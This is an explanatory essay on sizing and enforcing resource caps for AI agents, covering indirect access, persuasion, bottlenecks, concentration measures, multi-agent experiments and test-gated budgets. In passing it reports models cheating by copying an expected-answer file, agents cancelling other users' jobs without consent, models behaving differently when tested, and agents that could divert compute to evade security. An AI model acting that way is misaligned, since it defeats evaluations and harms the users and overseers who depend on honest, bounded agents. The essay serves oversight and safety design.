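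An agent that uses 0.2% of a company's chips may still be able to delete all of the company's customer records. To measure this kind of power, an operator can list everything the agent's credentials allow it to read, change or delete, and compare the list with what the task requires. The list has to include indirect access, such as a second password stored in a file that the agent's first password opens.

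### Information

Information can replace a large amount of a capped resource. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so an agent limited to one attempt a minute needs up to a week to open it. If it knows the first three digits, it needs at most ten minutes under the same limit.

Azarm and colleagues saw models use information in this way. In one task, GPT-5 mini was supposed to edit a file but instead opened the file with the expected answer and copied that over the file it was meant to edit. Grok 4 Fast issued 1,576 commands without ever opening the test files, and the researchers found no such cheating in its runs. It also gave up early on hard tasks and completed at most 43% in any version of the test, so lack of information was only part of the reason it didn't cheat.

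A limit on how much data an agent reads would not help much, because a password is only a few bytes long. The operator has to record which files the agent opens and decide in advance which ones matter. Decoy files can help, because an agent that opens one has looked somewhere its task gave it no reason to.

### Persuading people who hold resources

An agent can use resources that belong to others if it persuades them to act for it. Suppose 100 users, one of them an agent, each have 1% of a cluster, and the agent convinces 30 others to run its jobs. It then directs 31% of the cluster, although every account is within its cap. Christiano makes the same exception for people who hand their resources to an AI.

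Persuasion also works on AI agents. Mandiant's staff persuaded an internal assistant to copy out its company's code, and another agent could try the same approach using little of the capped resource.

The operator could measure how much money or computing power other people commit on the agent's advice. A purchasing assistant might use 0.1% of a company's budget while its recommendations determine 30% of what the company buys. The second figure better measures its influence, but it doesn't show whether the advice was honest, since people also follow good advice. It will miss some persuasion, because people don't always record or remember why they made a decision.

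### Small parts that everyone needs

The copper buyer could shut out its rivals by leasing the port's only loading berth, without buying any copper. Software has similar bottlenecks. In March 2016, a programmer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line piece of code, from a public library. Thousands of other programs depended on it, often without their developers knowing, and could not be built until the library restored it.

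On a 10,000-chip cluster, the program that assigns jobs to chips might run on a single chip. An agent that controlled this program would use 0.01% of the cluster but could leave the rest idle. To find parts like this, an operator can ask, for each thing the agent controls, how much of everyone else's work would stop if the agent withheld it and how long it would take to replace. Controlling a part gives an agent little power if the part can be replaced in a minute, even if all work stops without it. If replacing it would take a month, the operator should keep a spare or make sure that no single agent controls it.

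### A small share of the whole can be most of a part

Suppose the cluster's 10,000 chips are spread over 50 sites, with 200 at each. An agent capped at 1% may use 100 chips, which could be half the chips at one site. A hospital there that can't legally send patient data elsewhere would have to share the other 100 with the site's other users. The agent's share depends on which chips are counted, as Amaranth's share of the gas market depended on which contracts NYMEX counted.

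An operator can guard against this by calculating the agent's share of each part of the pool and capping the largest:

largest share = max(r₁/R₁, r₂/R₂, …),

where r₁ is what the agent uses at the first site and R₁ is that site's total. The same calculation works for hours of the day or delivery months.

The operator still has to decide how finely to divide the pool. If each chip counted as a separate part, every agent would have 100% of any chip it used, and the cap would forbid all use. A part should contain the units that its users can easily switch between, and no others. That is the site for the hospital, and the whole cluster for a student whose job can run anywhere.

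## How should the level of a cap be chosen?

To stop agents from crowding one another out, an operator needs to know how many of them share the pool and how much each one needs. To contain a faulty agent, the operator needs to know how much of the resource the agent would need to do serious harm. Simple arithmetic helps a great deal with crowding but much less with containment.

### How many agents share the pool

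If n agents may each use at most a fraction c of the pool, together they can use at most nc of it. They can use the whole pool only if nc is at least 1. The operator can be certain that they will never ask for more than there is only if nc is at most 1. Both conditions hold only when c = 1/n, which is an equal split. With a cap of 1% on a 10,000-chip cluster, the number of active agents makes this difference:

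| Active agents | Most they can request together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4,000 chips | At least 6,000 chips sit idle |
| 100 | 10,000 chips | The cluster is full if every agent uses its whole allowance |
| 250 | 25,000 chips | The operator may have to refuse 15,000 |

The number of active agents usually changes during the day. Suppose 20 are active at night and 200 at noon. The cap must be at least 5% to let the agents fill the cluster at night, but no more than 0.5% to ensure that their requests don't exceed its capacity at noon. No fixed cap does both, so the operator has to accept idle chips at night, refuse some requests at noon, or adjust the cap as the number of agents changes. If one actor can run many agents, the operator should count actors instead of agents.

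### Sharing out what a capped agent cannot take

An operator who wants no idle chips can give a capped agent's excess share to the other agents. *Computable Fairness* (Park and Kim, 2026) describes a way to do this without breaking the cap. Suppose four agents would get 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of a cluster, and the cap is 35%. Cutting the largest share to 35% frees 25% of the cluster. If the operator then scaled up all four shares to total 100% again, the largest would rise to about 47% and breach the cap.

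The operator should instead divide the freed 25% among the other three, in proportion to their shares. That raises their shares to about 41%, 16% and 8%. The second agent is now over the cap, so the operator cuts it to 35% and divides the excess between the last two. The final shares are 35%, 35%, 20% and 10%.

This procedure can't work if the caps add up to less than the whole pool. With a 35% cap and only two active agents, 30% would be left over. Park and Kim therefore raise the cap to 1/K, where K is the number of active agents, whenever 1/K is higher than the original cap. Two agents may then take half each, and an agent on its own may take everything, as with proportional sharing. An operator who wants containment has to keep the original cap and leave the surplus idle.

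### Limiting concentration

Instead of capping each agent, an operator can limit how unevenly the agents divide the whole pool. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The index is 0.1 for ten equal users and 1 for a single user. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal users that would produce the same concentration. If one user has 70% and three others have 10% each, the index is 0.52, about the same as for two equal users.

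Ruan and Zhang (2026) use this index in *AgentCity*, their design for a market where agents with different owners bid for tasks. They rescale it so that an equal split scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 0, then set a minimum score of 600. They say this keeps any one agent below about 63% of the tasks once there are at least 15 agents, but their formula gives nearly 66% with 15 agents and approaches 63% only as more join. Either way, one agent could do most of the tasks without the score falling below the minimum, or two agents could do almost 45% each.

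A share cap can give a stronger guarantee. If nobody has more than c and the shares add up to 1, the index (the sum of the squared shares) can't exceed c, because each squared share is at most c times the share itself. An operator who wants the pool to be at least as evenly spread as it would be among ten equal users can therefore set the cap at 10%. An agent can also check its own share without knowing everyone else's. Both methods have to measure shares by actor rather than by agent, since otherwise someone with 60% could split it equally among three agents and cut their contribution to the index from 0.36 to 0.12.

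### Whether to tell agents their cap

Tomašev and colleagues would keep some limits secret so that agents can't settle just below them. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) tested whether knowing the limit changes what agents ask for. The experiment, Resource Commons, is part of POLIS, a research programme on rules for groups of AI agents.

In each of 960 episodes, four agents shared 100 units of computing power. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and were worth, then made one request. If the requests totaled more than 100 units, each agent received a share proportional to its request. The episodes covered 24 situations, four models, two goals and five sets of rules. An agent's goal was either selfish, to get the most for its own user, or shared, to get the most for everyone.

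Three of the five sets of rules capped each request at 30 units, so nc was 1.2. Together the agents could use the whole resource, with a little room for excess requests. Under one set the agents didn't know the cap, under another they did, and under the third they knew it and were also told to request only what their task needed. The table counts requests for exactly 30 units from agents that needed less.

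| Rule | Selfish goal | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cap | 0 of 256 | 2 of 256 |
| Visible cap | 7 of 256 | 16 of 256 |
| Visible cap and instruction | 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

Some agents evidently treated the cap as a suggested amount. The effect was small, though, and one short instruction removed it, so this experiment gives little reason to keep caps secret. The agents had only one round, so they could not learn where a hidden cap was.

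The other two sets of rules were no cap at all and a congestion price, which charges agents for using a crowded resource. For one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, Abdullah X compared how efficiently the agents used the 100 units under the shared goal, where 1 is the best score:

| Rule | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 |
| Hidden cap | 0.958 |
| Visible cap | 0.903 |
| Visible cap and instruction | 0.930 |
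| Congestion price | 0.968 |

Abdullah X made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is worth testing further but isn't good evidence that a price beats a cap. The cap mostly repaired the harm done by the badly worded shared goal. Under that goal, some agents reasoned that they should request enough for the whole group, and several did so at once. Under the selfish goal, the same model scored 0.997 with no cap.

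### What agents do when capacity is short

Agents do not always hold back when a resource is scarce, which weakens the case for generous caps. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which three or four agents decided in each round whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. If every agent had chosen at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, requests would have exceeded capacity in 26% to 31% of rounds. Requests actually exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds for agents running smaller models and 72.5% for agents running larger models.

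All the agents saw the same recent history, so they tended to draw the same conclusion at the same time. Other settings varied between runs, so the comparison between large and small models is uncertain. The agents also earned a point for staying away from an overloaded round, so their scores didn't directly reward them for preventing one.

If four agents share two units, a limit of one unit each is a 50% cap, so nc, the number of agents times the cap, is 2. Lowering the cap to half a unit would prevent overload, but half a unit may be useless. The operator could instead allow each agent one request every two rounds, but would also have to assign turns, because otherwise all four could choose the same round.

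Ezaki and colleagues tried something similar with their nine agents and two servers, which could finish eight jobs between them. They gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1 and told it to use the smaller server if the number was below 0.22 and the larger one otherwise. Two models followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because how many agents got low numbers varied by chance. Under a looser rule, which let agents with high numbers choose freely, one model's average fell to 5.25 jobs, from 6.25 with no rule, because too many of its agents chose the smaller server.

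An operator who can't predict how many agents will turn up can use a price instead of a cap. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies a rule that divides a resource in proportion to bids, and cites a proof that selfish bidding under this rule achieves at least three-quarters of the best possible total value. But the rule doesn't limit any agent's share, so an agent that bids nine times as much as all the others combined gets 90% of the resource.

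Agents may also learn to keep the price down. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, the whole resource was worth 2 to each of two agents. If both bid selfishly, each offers 0.5, receives half and makes a profit of 0.5. The researchers pointed out in the prompt that lower bids would leave the shares unchanged, and the agents soon cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. If both settled at 0.1, each would still get half and make a profit of 0.9. Such low bids are a problem for an operator who relies on the price to discourage unnecessary use.

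*Worse Together* describes the experiment most like an ordinary workplace. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent managing a set of overnight jobs, and they all shared a token budget too small for all the jobs. Even when the agents could message one another, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved only 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

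As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. A lead agent that set priorities improved the results at every team size. The researchers did not test a cap for each user, which would have reserved part of the budget for every user but wouldn't have stopped one agent from cancelling another's jobs.

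### What a tight cap costs

One scenario from *Worse Together* is a good test of equal caps. Four users share 100 million tokens, but their jobs need 288 million. One user has 40 checks for a product launch, at 1.8 million tokens each. Another has ten experiments for a paper, at 5.4 million each. A third has 40 routine tests, also at 1.8 million each. The fourth has a two-stage job that needs about 90 million tokens but can wait until Friday.

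Suppose the operator caps each user at 25 million tokens, so that nc is 1. Suppose also that the two stages of the last job are the same size and that nobody starts a job they can't finish. The table compares this cap with a plan that ranks the jobs by importance, based on what the users say about them.

| Jobs | Finished under equal caps | Finished in order of importance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 launch checks | 13 | 40 |
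| 10 experiments | 4 | 5 |
| 40 routine tests | 13 | 0 |
| Two-stage job | Neither stage | Neither stage |
| Tokens used | 68 million | 99 million |

The equal caps leave almost a third of the budget unused and two-thirds of the launch checks undone. Setting nc to 1 makes full use possible but doesn't guarantee it, because jobs come in fixed sizes and some users need more than others. The researchers made the same point in their instructions to the lead agent: "an even split that finishes nothing helps nobody". An operator could reduce the loss by letting users lend each other tokens they can't use themselves.

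When jobs can wait, a tight cap delays them. Park and Kim simulated 1,000 users sharing a cluster through surges in demand, a loss of capacity and a period when one user flooded the system. They compared their capped scheduler with one that always served the highest-scoring user first. The two completed almost the same amount of work, but the average delay was 65.7 time steps with the capped scheduler and 41.2 with the other. The slowest 5% of jobs were delayed by at least 383 steps with the capped scheduler and at least 184 with the other.

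In return, the largest share that any user reached fell from 47% to 36%, and the time spent above the target share fell from 10.9% to 1.3%. Some time above the target remained because the cap limits a user's chance of being served next, and the share the user actually receives can be higher. Simply taking turns caused much longer delays, averaging 229 steps. Park and Kim did not compare their scheduler with established fair-sharing methods, and they note that real clusters are more complicated than the simulation.

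How much a delay matters depends on the deadline. When Ezaki and colleagues gave their agents a second round, all nine jobs finished, even though the agents still crowded onto one server. Similarly, an agent that needs 500 chip-hours takes one hour with 500 chips and five hours with 100. A cap of 100 chips does no harm if the result is due tomorrow, but it makes the agent miss the deadline if the result is due in two hours.

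### Thresholds with a proof behind them

For a few systems, researchers have proved that failure becomes possible at a particular share. One example is a consensus protocol, which lets computers agree on a single record, such as a list of payments, even if some of them are faulty or dishonest. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that computers exchanging unsigned messages can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of them are faulty or dishonest.

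The same limit applies when messages can arrive arbitrarily late. Suppose f of n members are faulty. They may never reply, so the others must be able to decide after hearing from n − f members. Any two groups of that size have at least n − 2f members in common. If all of those were faulty, they could tell each group something different, and the groups could reach conflicting decisions. To prevent this, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f. A group of 100 can tolerate 33 faulty members but not 34. If messages arrive on time and carry signatures, some protocols can tolerate more.

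Bitcoin has a different threshold. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of payments to a shared record and earn a reward for each one they add. A miner's chance of adding the next block equals its share of the total computing power. A miner with more than half can outpace all the others and rewrite recent payments, so the danger seemed to begin above one half.

Eyal and Sirer showed in 2013 that a miner can profit from breaking the rules with much less. In what they called selfish mining, the miner keeps new blocks secret and publishes them at the moment when they make the others' work worthless. This pays if the miner's share is greater than

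(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ),

where γ is the fraction of the other miners' computing power that sides with the selfish miner when two blocks compete. If nobody sides with the selfish miner, the threshold is a third. If half do, it is a quarter.

In June 2014 GHash.io, a pool in which many miners combined their computing power, briefly passed half of Bitcoin's total. The next month it pledged to stay below 39.99% and to ask miners to move to other pools if it came close. Nobody could enforce this voluntary cap. It was low enough to prevent a majority attack but too high to rule out selfish mining. A selfish miner with 40% of the computing power would earn 48% of the rewards under Eyal and Sirer's formula, even with no help from other miners.

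No comparable proof seems to exist that any particular share of computing power is safe to give an AI agent. The proofs for consensus and mining work because the rules of each system define what every member can do and what counts as failure. No equivalent definitions exist for an agent that can write code, use passwords and persuade people. Even the quarter-of-supply limit in commodity markets covers only one kind of harm, a shortage of goods to deliver.

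The consensus threshold does apply to AI agents that take part in a consensus protocol. Suppose 100 agents use one to decide which software updates to release, and 40 of them run the same model. One flaw in that model could make all 40 fail, which is more failures than the protocol can tolerate. The operator should therefore let no model run more than 33 of the agents.

### Ceilings tied to tests

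Without a proven threshold, an operator can start with a low cap and raise it as an agent passes tests. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) describes such a scheme for agents that spend money. The tests measure how well an agent follows instructions with little context, how well it resists invented facts, and whether it changes its judgement on an ethical dilemma when challenged. The agent's weakest score decides its tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling.

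Suppose an agent needs at least 0.5 on every test for a budget of 100 dollars and at least 0.7 for 1,000 dollars. An agent with scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.72 gets 1,000 dollars. Baxi also reduces the scores as they age. If they fall by 5% a month, the lowest is 0.68 after one month, and the agent's budget drops to 100 dollars until it passes again. Agents also face random checks in the meantime.

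Using the weakest score makes sense because an agent that ignores its instructions isn't made safer by being good at spotting false claims. Baxi's earlier tests of nine models found almost no correlation between model size and resistance to invented facts. Nine models are too few to settle the matter, but an operator shouldn't assume that a larger model warrants a higher cap.

Baxi proves that the penalties an agent could owe on its current contracts never exceed the ceiling for its tier. This follows directly from the rule that an agent can't take on contracts that would put it over the ceiling, so the proof shows that the ceiling works as a limit, but not that its level is safe. The paper gives no numbers for the budgets, only symbols. Baxi's delegation rule limits a chain of agents to the tier of its weakest member, but an owner could still get a larger total budget by having more agents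 certified.

Tests are also less informative if agents behave differently while taking them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that models are increasingly able to recognise a test and change their behaviour, and that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A good score may therefore justify a somewhat higher cap, but not one so high that a single failure would be a disaster.

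### Computing power that agents allocate themselves

Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that do research inside the companies that build them. They cite Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. Agents led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means an agent did most of a task from a general request while people supervised.

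An agent that chooses its own experiments could use the company's chips for its own ends, such as getting better at evading security. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore propose that companies report how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments without human approval. The figure would cover both single agents and groups that can coordinate, so splitting the work among many agents would not hide the total.

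One proposal is for companies to disclose what share of their research chips their agents can assign without asking anyone. It sets no ceiling, but a ceiling would need that figure. If a company has 100,000 chips for research and its agents can assign 5,000 of them without asking, the share is 5%. A regulator could watch whether that share grows and compare companies.

The figure would mean little if human approval were only a formality, because a company could report zero while its staff approved whatever the agents suggested. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. For the most important decisions, they suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. An operator could use the same test on requests for chips.

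Outsiders would also need to check the reports. METR assessed Anthropic's research this autumn and had planned to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety. Pistillo and colleagues note that this check was dropped partway through, which is one reason they don't expect voluntary reporting to be enough.

### When to reset a cap

An operator should recalculate a cap whenever the number of actors changes substantially, since that changes nc. The operator should also recalculate it as the pool grows and models improve, because at recent rates a fixed share of the world's AI computing power allows about 26 times as much work after a year. Any change to the agent itself is another reason to recalculate. In Baxi's scheme, altering a model's weights or architecture cancels its test results. An operator should treat new tools and new passwords the same way, because either can make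 an agent more powerful without any change to the model.

Usage records can show whether a cap is too high or too low. If an agent never uses more than a tenth of its allowance, the operator can lower the cap with little effect on the agent's work. If agents often reach their caps while chips sit idle, the caps are probably preventing useful work. Idle chips alone don't prove this, since Ezaki and colleagues' agents left a server unused even though they had no cap.

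Automating reductions is safer than automating increases. Baxi's ceilings fall as test results age and rise only after a new test, so an operator who forgets to review an agent leaves it with a lower ceiling. Park and Kim's cap rises automatically when other users leave, so an agent can gain chips without anyone deciding it should.

Users also can't plan a week's work around a cap that may change every hour. An operator could publish the cap for a month at a time and keep the power to lower it in an emergency. If the operator lowers a cap from 100 chips to 60 and lets running jobs finish, no work is lost, but an agent that has just started a month-long job on 100 chips keeps them all for another month.
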